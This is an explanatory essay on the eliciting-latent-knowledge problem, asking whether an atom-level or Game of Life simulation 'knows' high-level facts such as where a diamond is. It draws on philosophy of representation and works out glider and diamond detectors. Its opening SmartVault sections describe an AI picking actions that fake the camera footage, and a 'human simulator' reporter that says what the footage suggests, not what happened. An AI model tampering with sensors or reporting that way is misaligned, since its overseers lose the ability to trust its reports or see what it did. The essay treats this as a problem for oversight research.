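# Whether a fine-grained simulation knows the high-level facts it implies

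## A predictor that simulates atoms and is asked about a diamond

A computer program can forecast what a camera will show without having variables for the objects people see in the picture. AI safety researchers ask whether such a program still knows about those objects, and what it would take to extract that knowledge. They usually discuss the question using the SmartVault, an imaginary building that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) invented for *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group.

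The SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. They are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of that AI is a predictor, a system that uses past observations (and perhaps planned actions) to predict what an observer will see next. This one takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and outputs the footage that would follow. The AI runs the predictor on many sequences, scores the predicted footage by how good it would look to a person, and carries out the sequence with the highest score.

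Some sequences end with a fake stone on the pedestal, or with a camera that no longer shows the room, and the footage looks perfect. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any number of sensors, and partly because the owner would then be in an arms race with the owner's own security system. They wanted to ask the predictor about the diamond instead. They expected an answer because the predictor correctly predicted the footage after a long chain of actions that included the tampering, and it is hard to see how it could have done so if nothing inside it reflected the tampering. So they say it seems that the predictor "knows" (their quotation marks).

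A second system, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the predicted scene. In the 2021 report, the reporter is an extra output on the same neural network, so the two share the computation that determines what is going on. To work out what a good reporter would do, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities describing those dependencies. The human's net has a node for the diamond's location, with values like "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor's net has one node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position, so no node represents the diamond's location.

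A direct translator is a reporter that answers by mapping the predictor's own state into human terms. It loops over the atoms' positions, finds the diamond, and answers with whichever of the human's options covers those coordinates. A human simulator answers what a human would conclude from only the actions and the footage, including the footage the predictor expects. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing an untouched pedestal. The direct translator answers that the diamond is in the robber's pack, while the human simulator answers that it is in the vault. The two give the same answer whenever a person could tell from the footage what had happened, so training on such cases could produce either one.

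Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they can't precisely specify what the translating functions should do in general, or even say why anyone should expect such functions to exist. This hardly matters for the (x, y, z) net, where the right function is obvious. But that example is easy because if the value at a position can be "diamond", matter has already been sorted into diamond and everything else, and the function only has to look up the right position.

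Without that help, the predictor is a fine-grained simulation, which makes predictions by stepping a detailed low-level state, such as a list of atoms, forward under fixed rules. No entry in the list is for a diamond. The human's model contains diamonds and robbers, while the predictor's contains atoms, and this difference in the kinds of thing they contain is called an ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues use "atoms and the void" as a standard example, though they doubt that real AI systems will differ from people so cleanly. They worry more about models whose contents nobody would recognise as lower-level or higher-level than our own, or as abstractions at all. The atomic predictor is still a useful example because its state and rules are written down, so anybody can say in full what it represents, which nobody can do for a trained network. If people still disagree about whether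 it knows where the diamond is, they must be disagreeing about what knowing requires.

### States, rules and facts

Write s for the low-level state, the full list of values the simulation holds at one moment. For a room of classical atoms that means the type, position and velocity of each atom. A rule F steps the state forward, so that F(s) is the state one tick later (where the vault's actions matter, F takes the action as a second input). An observation function g turns a state into what the camera shows, for instance by working out how much light falls on each part of the sensor. The forecast for three ticks ahead is then

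g(F(F(F(s))))

and for a later moment one writes more Fs.

A high-level fact, such as "the diamond is in the room", is also a function of the state, H(s), whose value is yes or no. (If the fact depends on history, H takes a sequence of states instead.) The forecast uses F to move atoms according to the forces on them and g to add up light, and neither function calls H. Every prediction can therefore be correct to the last pixel even if nothing has ever computed H and nobody has defined "diamond".

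In general, H cannot be determined from the footage. Let s be a state with the diamond on its pedestal and s′ a state in which the diamond has gone and a screen in front of the lens shows a picture of it. Then g(s) = g(s′), but H(s) is yes and H(s′) is no. A reporter that receives only the output of g must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A reporter that reads the state at least has the information needed to answer correctly in both cases.

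The two states may also produce different footage later. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the robber's fake screen rips on camera long after the theft. To forecast the rip, the simulation has to preserve the difference between s and s′ through all the intervening ticks, during which the footage is identical. It stores that difference in the coordinates of the atoms that make up the screen, but no variable labels it "tampering".

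This account is simplified, because no camera could supply the exact position of every atom. A real predictor would hold a probability distribution over many possible states, and the probability that the diamond is in the room would be the total weight of the states for which H returns yes. This takes more computation, but the predictor still doesn't use H to produce its forecast.

### A smaller world

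Atoms are awkward to reason about on paper. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, has the same structure and fits on squared paper. Its world is a grid of cells, each live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every tick all the cells change together:

- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live;
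- every other cell is dead at the next tick.

These rules are F, and the state s is the whole grid. Certain arrangements of live cells behave like objects. The best known is the glider, five live cells that change shape for four ticks and then recover their original shape one cell further along the diagonal:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
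. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

A glider on an otherwise empty grid goes on like this forever. People who work with Life often talk about where a glider is heading and what it will hit, but the rules are defined only in terms of cells and their neighbours. "There is a glider here" is an H, and a program can run Life perfectly for a million ticks without ever evaluating it.

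In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to make the vault problem exact. Their predictor models individual cells, while their imagined humans observe only g, the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. These people can still infer objects from the counts, much as we infer an apple from a round red blob. For example, when a glider crosses from one block to the next, the first block's count falls by five and the second's rises by five. The predictor starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, eliminates the histories that disagree with the counts so far, rescales the remaining probabilities, and uses them to make its forecasts.

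The pair s and s′ has a counterpart in Life that anyone can check by hand. The boat is a motionless five-cell pattern. If an otherwise empty block has either a boat or a glider in the middle, the count is five at every tick until the glider reaches the edge. A glider takes four ticks to move one cell, so if it starts 100 cells from the edge, the counts will not differ for roughly 400 ticks. During that time the predictor's forecasts depend on which pattern is there, even though no number in the grid represents "glider".

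### Where the question came from

The question predates the SmartVault and was first asked about goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of holding a region of space at some temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent is given a quantum model in which atoms are not basic, and perhaps do not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc proposed mapping the states of the new model back to those of the old one so that the agent could keep applying its old goal, and worked this out in small models of much the same form as s, F and g, with probabilities in place of certainties. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor of four squares, then discovers that there are five. A computer search matched the ends to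 the ends and split the middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, and the agent still wanted the right-hand end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it took too much computation for large models. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, introduced the diamond with the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible given practically unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky picked diamond because physics defines it crisply, as carbon atoms with covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. Even with a goal that clear and that much computing power, it is still hard to find the diamonds in the agent's own model of the world, which became known as the ontology identification problem. Christiano and colleagues name de Blanc's paper as the earliest write-up of the problem that they know of.

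A companion page, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, distinguishes two cases. In the first, an arbitrary program predicts a webcam's output well. The program may contain an atomically detailed model of the world, but no general rule leads from it to a number of diamonds, because nobody knows the model's format or where to look for it. In the second, an agent considers only simulated worlds of classical atoms, in a format its programmers chose. The instruction "count the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms" runs directly on any future this agent considers. (The agent fails for another reason, because the real universe is not made of classical atoms.) The fine-grained simulation in the diamond question is readable in the same way, at least to begin with, so the remaining problem is level of detail rather than locating the atoms. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational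 Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, treats level of detail as one broad category within a family of problems that people had been treating as a single problem.

### Three answers

Whether the atomic predictor knows that the diamond is in the room depends on what counts as knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition. They stick to cases where they think nobody would seriously dispute that the system knew better. This is a sensible way to test training methods, but it doesn't help much here, because people do dispute cases like a bare list of atoms. The answer also affects what one can fairly ask of a reporter, since "eliciting" knowledge assumes that the predictor has it.

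One could answer that the predictor knows about the diamond explicitly, in a form that takes little or no further computation to read off, though people disagree about how little it must take. The argument is that s already lists the position of every carbon atom in the room, and a diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, so the fact is already in the list for any reporter to read.

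Another view is that the predictor knows the fact implicitly, meaning that what it holds implies the fact but extracting it takes more work. In favour of this view, two rooms with the same atoms in the same places cannot differ over whether they contain a diamond, so s determines whether there is one, but nobody can act on the answer until something computes H.

Alternatively, the predictor may not know H at all, because no step of F or g depends on the value of H. On this view, a reporter that works out H from s discovers it for itself, much as a chemist does by analyzing a sample.

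## Ways a representation can carry a fact

Philosophers, logicians and psychologists have defined "explicit" and "implicit" in conflicting ways. To compare their definitions, take a Game of Life board that is empty apart from one glider. Write each cell as (column, row), counting columns from the left and rows from the top, and let the glider's address be the top left corner of the three-by-three box around it. The fact in question is that there is now a glider at (4, 10). A computer might hold the board in any of these forms:

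```
plain list      (5,10) (6,11) (4,12) (5,12) (6,12)
labelled list   (5,10) (6,11) (4,12) (5,12) (6,12)   register: glider at (4,10)
earlier board   (2,7)  (3,8)  (1,9)  (2,9)  (3,9)    12 ticks ago
```

Cells missing from a list are dead. The labelled list is the plain list plus a register, which is a slot in memory for one extra item. The earlier board gives the cells that were live 12 ticks ago. Under Life's rules, the glider moves from (1, 7) to (4, 10) in that time. An earlier board might not contain a glider. For example, the R-pentomino, a different five-cell pattern, produces its first glider at tick 69.

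### What the stored facts imply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). His definition of explicit representation, quoted in Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), requires a physical structure that has a meaning and is in a part of the system where it can affect what the system does. The system must also have a mechanism for reading the structure. The register in the labelled list meets this definition if some part of the program reads it. It doesn't if the program writes "glider at (4, 10)" there but never reads it.

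For Dennett, a fact is represented implicitly if it follows logically from what is represented explicitly. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) gives the example of a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears". The system implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never derived this. In the same way, the plain list implies that there is a glider, given what "glider" means and the convention about dead cells.

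The earlier board is harder to classify because five coordinates from 12 ticks ago imply nothing about the present unless Life's rules are available as premises. A program could store the rules as statements, but an ordinary Life program has them only as instructions that the machine carries out, and instructions are not premises. So by Dennett's rule, the glider is implicit in the earlier board only if somebody has written the rules down as data.

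Tacit representation covers what is built into a system. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which answers "4" to "2 + 2" without storing that fact or any rule of arithmetic. Its engineers arranged the circuits to produce the right answers. (A calculator that looked up sums in a stored table would represent them explicitly, as Spitzer notes.) A Life program likewise moves gliders correctly without storing any statement about how they move. This know-how concerns gliders in general, so it can't be how any of the three files carries the fact about (4, 10).

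It isn't clear that the know-how counts as representation either. Spitzer argues that tacit representations are real representations. He uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's test, on which a structure represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. The calculator's circuits pass, since engineers designed them to do arithmetic. Life's rules seem to fail the second condition. Conway did not design them with gliders in mind, and his colleague Richard Guy noticed the first one while following the R-pentomino. An atomic simulation could pass or fail. If somebody adjusted the forces between carbon atoms until simulated diamonds had the right hardness, those forces have a function that Conway's rules lack.

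### A logic with two kinds of belief

The computer scientist Hector Levesque formally defined the difference between stored and implied beliefs in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). Ordinary logics of belief use possible worlds, which are complete descriptions in which every sentence is either true or false and never both. In these logics, a system believes whatever is true in all the worlds it has not ruled out. If p and "p implies q" are both true in all those worlds, so is q. The system therefore believes every consequence of its beliefs, however remote, which no real person or computer does.

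Levesque kept worlds for implicit belief and used something looser, called situations, for explicit belief. A situation may support the truth of a basic sentence, its falsity, neither or both. It supports "not p" if it supports the falsity of p, "p and q" if it supports each part, and "p or q" if it supports at least one part. ("p implies q" is short for "not p, or q".) Let S be the set of situations that the system's explicit beliefs leave open, and let W be the set of possible worlds that make true everything supported by at least one situation in S. Then, for any sentence α without belief operators in it:

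- Bα (the system explicitly believes α) holds if every situation in S supports α;
- Lα (the system implicitly believes α) holds if α is true in every world in W.

Implicit belief includes every consequence of what the system believes, because it covers whatever is true in all the worlds in W. Explicit belief can leave consequences out. Suppose S contains just two situations. The first supports p and q. The second supports both p and "not p", but neither q nor "not q". Both situations support p, and both support "not p, or q", the first because it supports q and the second because it supports "not p". So the system explicitly believes p and that p implies q, but not q, because the second situation doesn't support q. No possible world can make p both true and false, so the second situation contributes no worlds to W. Every world in W therefore comes from the first situation and makes q true,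 which means the system implicitly believes q.

The proof works, but it depends on a situation that contradicts itself. When a program stores p and "p implies q" but not q, the usual reason is that it has not yet done the inference, which has nothing to do with contradictions. In Levesque's logic, the same program explicitly believes "q, or else both p and not p", because every situation that supports the two stored sentences must support one or the other. It would be strange for a program to derive this before deriving q.

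Suppose the system believes the plain list, including which cells are dead. If "glider at (4, 10)" is a separate basic sentence, and the system also believes a definition saying that these cells imply it, then the glider is implicit and not explicit, just like q. Without the definition it is neither. But "glider at (4, 10)" could instead be shorthand for the relevant facts about cells, joined by "and". A situation that supports all the parts supports the whole, so the system explicitly believes in the glider. If the corresponding descriptions for every address and phase are then joined by "or", the system explicitly believes that there is a glider somewhere, even on a board of a billion cells that nothing has searched. Levesque was mainly interested in systems with gaps in their information, where much of the work is reasoning by cases. On a complete board, which has no gaps, whether a belief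 counts as explicit depends more on the choice of vocabulary than on the amount of computing.

### Consequences nobody has drawn

Many people find it far too generous to say that a representation carries every fact it implies. Dennett saw this difficulty and accepted it. On his view, if a machine stores Euclid's axioms and proves theorems from them, those theorems were implicit in it before it proved them, and so were all the theorems it will never manage to prove.

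In Life on an unlimited grid, the starting board and the rules determine whether some other pattern will ever appear. No program can give the right answer for every choice of board and pattern, because people have built working computers out of Life patterns, which makes the general question as hard as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If the rules are stored as statements, the answer is still implicit in the board by Dennett's definition. In an atomic simulation, the same definition covers every fact about the room that the atoms determine, including facts that would take billions of years to extract.

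In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh describes computation as a process of making implicit information explicit. Someone who calculates the cube root of 125 starts with a description that isn't explicitly about 5 and ends with one that is. The question is whether anyone can state the difference precisely.

The word "implicit" seems to cover two kinds of knowledge. People can be said to know implicitly what follows from their beliefs before they have worked it out, and given time they will work out some of it. Psychologists also call knowledge of grammar implicit, but most speakers could never put that knowledge into words, however long they thought about it. The plain list resembles the first kind, since a suitable program could read the glider off it. The information a Life program contains about how gliders move is more like knowledge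 of grammar, because the program has no way of turning its own instructions into a statement about gliders.

### Information in what a system does

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks how a system can contain information when no structure in it has that content. He starts from a story of Dennett's, who once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting the rival's play, although nothing in that program had that content.

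Sometimes a program carries a fact in its flow of control. Cummins imagines a program that diagnoses faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Once it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, whether or not it has recorded this anywhere. Likewise, a Life program that drew a red box around each glider would have the information that a glider was there when it started drawing the box.

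Information can also depend on the surroundings. Directions such as "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" lead to a particular house, but nobody can infer its location from the starting point and the directions alone. Nor could anyone tell whether two sets of directions lead to the same house without walking the routes or tracing them on a map.

Another case is a rule that the system executes. Suppose the chess program does contain an instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins denies that the program therefore believes it should do so. It carries out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The instruction may be written in a file on the disk, but the interpreter (the software that runs the chess program) reads that file. The chess program itself never uses the instruction as a premise or checks it against evidence. It does represent the positions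 of the pieces, because it creates records of them and reasons from those records.

On this account, the earlier board stored as a bare file is like the directions, with Life's rules in place of the streets. If the file is loaded into a Life program, the rules are inside the system, which executes them. In both cases, the file and the rules together can carry the information that there will be a glider at (4, 10), even though no structure means it. The plain list doesn't fit any of these cases, because its cells already form a glider before any program runs. Under Dennett's rule, the fact that they form a glider is implicit because the stored cells entail it. Cummins ties inexplicit information to rules that a system executes, so his account has no obvious place for this fact.

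### The effort of getting a fact out

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. The usual example is numerals. A decimal numeral shows how a number breaks down into powers of ten, and a binary numeral shows how it breaks down into powers of two. The decimal numeral 40 ends in a zero, so a reader sees at once that the number is divisible by ten. In binary the same number is 101000, and a reader who knows binary can tell from the three final zeros that it is divisible by eight. Either numeral fixes all the facts about forty, but it takes some arithmetic to find that the decimal form is divisible by eight or the binary form by ten.

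The plain list makes it easy to count the live cells, since the count is the length of the list. It is harder to tell whether a given cell has live neighbours, because they may be anywhere in the list. Storing the whole grid as ones and zeros makes neighbours easy to find but live cells tedious to count. Neither format makes the glider as easy to find as the register does.

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) turns this into two definitions. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, anything that can be inferred easily and quickly from what is explicit in either can also be inferred easily and quickly from what is explicit in the other. Larkin and Simon admit that "easily" and "quickly" are imprecise, because both depend on which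 operations are available and how fast they run.

The plain list and the labelled list are informationally equivalent, since anyone who has the cells can work out the register. The register has to be kept up to date, because four ticks later the glider is at (5, 11) and the old label is false. The earlier board generally contains information that the plain list has lost, because different boards in Life can lead to the same present. For example, a live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next tick, so two earlier boards that differ only by one such cell far from the glider become identical. If we also know that the board has never held anything except this glider, we can recover the glider's position 12 ticks ago by moving it back three cells along the diagonal. All three files are then informationally equivalent, provided the rules are also available.

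The three representations still require different amounts of computation. A program asked about the glider can copy the answer from the register. With the plain list, it has to find the right cells and recognise the pattern, and with the earlier board, it has to step forward 12 ticks before doing the same. But the earlier board is the quickest of the three for finding where the cells were 12 ticks ago.

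Larkin and Simon divide such work into search, recognition and inference, and stress that it depends on the reader as much as on the page. Anyone can see which squares of a chessboard are empty, but a strong player also sees an open file, a line of vacant squares running up the board from the player's side. They suggest that the player uses a mental rule to notice an empty square in the first row, follow the column up until it meets a piece, and remember the result. People without the rule may see only separate empty squares. Larkin and Simon also point out that someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic will have great difficulty reading it in Roman letters, even if that person reads English every day.

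Kirsh (2003), in *Implicit and Explicit Representation*, treats explicitness as a matter of degree: the less computation a given system needs to extract and use information, the more explicit that information is. The numeral "5" represents five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, because an English speaker can read the value straight off. At the explicit end of the scale, the system gets the information in constant time (the time doesn't grow with the size of the problem), or at least quickly, without much help from the rest of the system. Kirsh also gives the example of a sentence made up of the word "police" five times, which is grammatical and means roughly that police who are policed by other police themselves police the police. Most people can't work out this meaning even though they can see every word, so by Kirsh's measure it isn't explicit for them.

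The constant-time test gives odd results when applied strictly. Most written sentences would fail it, because longer sentences take longer to read. The fact that there is a glider at (4, 10) may pass if the program can look up any cell directly, since checking a known address means looking at a fixed number of cells on a board of any size. Finding out whether there is a glider anywhere takes longer on larger boards. Starting from the earlier board, the work also grows with the number of ticks.

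At the far end of Kirsh's scale, a system doesn't represent information even implicitly, because it has no connection or procedure that can reliably use it. Kirsh's example is a vision program that recovers three-dimensional shapes from a pair of images and works only where the shapes of objects change smoothly. Its designer needs to know this, but the program does not implicitly represent the assumption if it has no terms for smoothness and can't recover it. A bare Life program has no terms for gliders, so by this standard the plain list does not represent the glider for that program. Adding a detector would make the list represent the glider without changing any cell. The same would apply to the diamond, so Kirsh's answer about a fine-grained simulation depends on whether the reporter is part of the system.

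Steiner thinks the ease-of-use view puts the emphasis in the wrong place, because explicitness should depend on the representation itself rather than on what a system can do with it. Some of the brain's modules seem to hold information in a distinct form and act on it, even though the rest of the brain has no access to it. Under the ease-of-use view, this information would not be explicit. The view also doesn't distinguish information that a system could call up from information that is active in it now. Steiner instead proposes that a fact is explicit in a system at a given moment if the system then contains a distinct structure whose function is to carry that fact. The structure may be spread out and share parts with others, as long as it doesn't coincide completely with the structure for another fact.

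The register passes Steiner's test even if only one sealed-off part of the program can read it. The entries in the plain list have the function of recording live cells. Treating the five entries that make up the glider as a single structure doesn't give them the function of recording a glider. This verdict seems right for a file somebody designed. The test would be harder to apply to a trained network, where nobody assigned the functions and people would have to argue about what each structure is for.

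### Free rides

A representation sometimes supplies a consequence without anyone having to derive it. If you draw a circle for sparrows inside a circle for birds, and then a circle for animals around the birds, the sparrow circle is also inside the animal circle. Atsushi Shimojima called this a "free ride" in *On the Efficacy of Representation* (1996). Similarly, in geometry, a drawing of two parallel lines crossed by a third includes the eight angles this creates, although Larkin and Simon point out that the problem may mention only the lines.

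A simulation provides many free rides of this kind, because it gets high-level facts right as a by-product of updating cells or moving atoms. If a glider starts on a collision course with a block (a motionless two-by-two square), running the rules produces whatever the collision leaves behind, though nobody has stated a law about gliders hitting blocks. Similarly, if an atomic simulation starts with the positions of the atoms in a diamond and a tilting pedestal, the diamond will slide off, though the simulation contains no theory of sliding.

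But a free ride also requires someone who can see the result. This is easy to forget with the circles, because people see at a glance that one circle is inside another. A person looking at a picture of a Life board may see the glider just as easily. A program that has the same board as a list of numbers needs a rule for recognising gliders, and then has to run it. The only facts that need no such step are those the system can read as directly as its ordinary values, such as whether a particular cell is live or where a particular atom is. For gliders and diamonds, the simulation saves the reporter from having to infer what happened to them, but the reporter still has to find and recognise them.

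For the fact that there is now a glider at (4, 10), the definitions come out like this:

| Definition | Plain list | Labelled list | Earlier board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | implicit | explicit, if something reads the register | implicit if the system stores the rules as statements, otherwise absent |
| Levesque, "glider" as shorthand for cell facts | explicit | explicit | implicit if the system believes the rules, otherwise absent |
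| Levesque, "glider" as a separate sentence with a believed definition | implicit | explicit | implicit if the system believes the rules, otherwise absent |
| Cummins | absent | explicit, if the program can use the register as a premise | implicit, through the rules the program executes |
| Kirsh, system without a glider detector | absent | explicit, if the program can read and use the register | absent |
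| Kirsh, system with a glider detector | implicit, or explicit if the check is quick enough | explicit | implicit, and further from explicit with every extra tick |
| Steiner | not explicit | explicit | not explicit |

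## Detecting gliders, diamonds and galaxies in a low-level state

By Kirsh's measure, a plain list of cells represents a glider only for a system that has a glider detector, and the faster the detector runs, the more explicit the glider is. A simple detector can work by matching templates. A glider has four phases and can travel in four diagonal directions, which makes 16 patterns, each of which fits in a three-by-three box. Adding a border of dead cells turns each pattern into a five-by-five template. The detector compares every template with every possible position on the board and reports a glider wherever all 25 cells match.

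On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a template fits in 996 × 996 positions, so the full search takes

996 × 996 × 16 × 25 ≈ 397 million

comparisons of single cells. One step of the simulation reads each of the million cells along with its eight neighbours, which is 9 million reads. The search therefore costs about as much as 44 steps. A less clumsy program reads the 25 cells at each position once, treats them as a 25-digit binary number, and checks whether it is one of the 16 numbers that mean "glider". That takes about 25 million reads, or fewer than three steps. Both costs grow in proportion to the number of cells, so the ratio is much the same on a bigger board. And if somebody runs Life for 10,000 ticks and searches only the last board, even the clumsy search adds less than half a per cent to the total.

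The border is needed because the five cells might otherwise be part of something bigger, such as a large clump of debris, which can contain a glider's three-by-three pattern without behaving like a glider. Even with a one-cell border, a live cell just outside it can share a dead neighbour with the glider, and this may bring the dead cell to life and disrupt the pattern at the next tick. A border two cells wide guarantees one tick of normal flight, a border three cells wide guarantees two, and so on. Life's rules don't determine whether a glider that will be disrupted at the next tick still counts as a glider, so whoever writes the detector has to choose.

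### A glider over time

A match in one frame shows only that a shape is present. Gliders move, and a single frame of Life contains no motion, because a cell is only live or dead, whereas a simulated atom also has a velocity. The five cells may belong to a glider that has crossed half the board, or they may be debris that has just formed this shape. Under a different rule, such as one that left every cell unchanged, the same five cells would never move.

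A detector that can use Life's rules can check a match by running the area around it for four ticks and looking for the same shape one cell further along the diagonal. Nothing in Life spreads faster than one cell per tick, so the result depends on a patch of only 13 by 13 cells. The detector can't run the rules backwards in the same way, so it needs earlier frames to show that a glider has been moving.

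The philosopher Steinhart (2012), in *Ontology in the Game of Life*, worked out what a definition of a glider would have to include if gliders last over time. Steinhart goes through seven proposals, each of which repairs a fault in the one before:

| | A glider is | What is wrong with this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any five points in the right shape | the points may be dead |
| 2 | five live points in the right shape at one moment | a glider lasts longer than a moment |
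| 3 | a numbered sequence of sets of live points | the order comes from the numbers and not from the glider |
| 4 | a chain of linked pairs of sets: (A, B), (B, C), (C, D) | the sets may come from any places and times |
| 5 | a chain in which each set comes one tick after the last | one set need not produce the next |
| 6 | a chain in which Life's rule turns each set into the next | the shapes need not repeat |
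| 7 | a chain like the sixth that starts with a shape from the glider's cycle of four | |

Steinhart counts two patterns as the same shape only if one is a shifted copy of the other, without rotation or reflection. The 16 patterns therefore form four cycles of four shapes, one for each direction of travel.

The seventh definition and the templates sometimes give different results. Steinhart's definition requires a glider's own live points to be live on the board, but the points around them can have any value. It also sets no minimum length for the chain, so one correct step is enough. A clump that contains the right five cells now and the right five a tick later therefore contains a glider by this definition, but the templates would reject it for having live cells in the border. The templates would accept a glider in its last tick before a crash, which cannot begin a chain if the cells that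 should come next never appear. Steinhart takes no side on whether gliders really exist. A detector can be built without settling that question, but it needs a rule for when to report a glider.

### Carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours

Yudkowsky defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. These are easy to count in the hypothetical simulation described on Arbital, which stores a list of bonded atoms next to each atom. A simulation that stores only types, positions and velocities doesn't record bonds, so a detector has to infer them, usually from distance. Each atom in diamond has four nearest neighbours at 0.154 nanometres, and the next closest are at 0.252, so a detector could treat any two carbon atoms closer than 0.2 nanometres as bonded and count the carbon atoms with four such neighbours.

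This count includes atoms that are not in diamond. A neopentane molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms, each of which is bonded to three hydrogen atoms. The central atom meets the definition, but neopentane is a gas at room temperature. About 0.4 litres of it contains as many qualifying atoms as a one-carat diamond.

It also leaves out atoms that do belong to a diamond. An atom on the surface has fewer than four carbon neighbours because there is no carbon on its outer side. This affects only about one atom in seven million in a one-carat stone, but a much larger share in very small pieces. In adamantane, a molecule whose ten carbon atoms form a single cage of the diamond lattice, no carbon atom has four carbon neighbours.

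Materials scientists use a stricter test that looks one shell further out. Maras and colleagues published it in 2016, in an appendix to a paper about defects in germanium grown on silicon, and OVITO's *Identify diamond structure*, a page from the manual of a program for analysing atomic simulations, explains the steps. For each atom:

1. Find its four nearest neighbours.
2. Find the nearest neighbours of each of those four. Leaving out the original atom, this gives 4 × 3 = 12 second neighbours.
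3. Work out how the 12 second neighbours are arranged around the original atom.

The 12 atoms are arranged as face-centred cubic in ordinary (cubic) diamond and as hexagonal close-packed in hexagonal diamond, a rarer form of carbon. Both are regular ways of stacking equal balls as tightly as possible. The program tells them apart by common neighbour analysis, which looks at which atoms are close to which. Two atoms count as close, or linked, if the distance between them is within a cut-off, usually set for these arrangements at about 1.21 times the average distance from the central atom to the 12. In both arrangements, the central atom and any one of the 12 have four neighbours in common, with two links among those four. The two links never share an atom in the face-centred cubic arrangement, but in the hexagonal one they do for six of the 12 atoms.

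Common neighbour analysis doesn't work directly on diamond, because two bonded atoms have no neighbours in common and the second and third shells are too close together for a cut-off to separate them reliably. Using the neighbours of each atom's neighbours avoids both problems.

An atom gets the full label "cubic diamond" only if all 16 of its first and second neighbours are in the right places. OVITO also has two partial labels for atoms that don't meet this condition, one for those bonded to a fully labelled atom and one for those a bond further away. On a clean crystal face, the two outermost layers of atoms get partial labels, which mark them as part of the crystal and let the user decide whether to count them. Hexagonal diamond has the same three labels, and a label for everything else brings the total to seven.

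Even with the second shell included, the test should classify the central carbon atom of a neopentane molecule as cubic diamond, because it uses the positions of atoms and ignores which element they belong to. In a molecule at rest, the 12 hydrogen atoms lie within about seven degrees of the directions of diamond's second neighbours. With ordinary bond lengths they are 0.216 nanometres from the centre, which puts the cut-off for links between them at 0.261 nanometres. Each hydrogen atom has four others within 0.252 nanometres, and the next is 0.308 nanometres away, so the links are the same as in diamond. Silicon and germanium crystals also pass because they have the same lattice as diamond, which is why the test was useful to Maras and colleagues. If the program is set to ignore everything except carbon atoms, neopentane fails, because it has five carbon atoms and the test needs 17.

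Heat makes atoms vibrate and pressure squeezes them together, so real positions never match the ideal ones exactly. OVITO's *Polyhedral template matching* describes an alternative method for strongly vibrating or strained crystals. It compares each atom's surroundings with ideal templates, and the user sets how large a mismatch to accept. Deciding which atoms count as neighbours also requires a rule. Ulugöl, Smallenburg and Filion (2025) examined a widely used one that is meant to avoid cut-offs altogether. They found that where particles have few nearest neighbours, it tends to include many that lie beyond the nearest shell, and they proposed a correction. The supposedly crisp definition now depends on a choice of elements, a choice of shells and at least one numerical tolerance. Arbital also raises the question of whether carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon with the same chemistry, should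 count as carbon.

### One stone in a room

A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams. Twelve grams of carbon contain 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, so the stone contains about 10²². If finding an atom's neighbours and classifying it takes 1,000 operations, a full scan of the stone takes 10²⁵ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about four months.

One scan takes an amount of computation comparable to one step of the simulation, which calculates the forces on each atom from its neighbours. Simulations of atoms usually advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, so one second of footage takes about 10¹⁵ steps, and a single scan adds a negligible amount to the total.

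The detector also has to find the diamond. The air in a vault of 50 cubic metres contains about 2.5 × 10²⁷ atoms, and just checking whether each one is carbon would take the same supercomputer 80 years. The results wouldn't help much, because the carbon dioxide in that air contains some 50 times as many carbon atoms as the diamond. But the detector doesn't need to check every atom if it is given the diamond's expected size and the simulation stores atoms by location. It can sample the room at points one millimetre apart, since a one-carat diamond is several millimetres across and can't fit between them. Classifying 100 atoms at each of the 5 × 10¹⁰ points takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, which the supercomputer finishes in five milliseconds.

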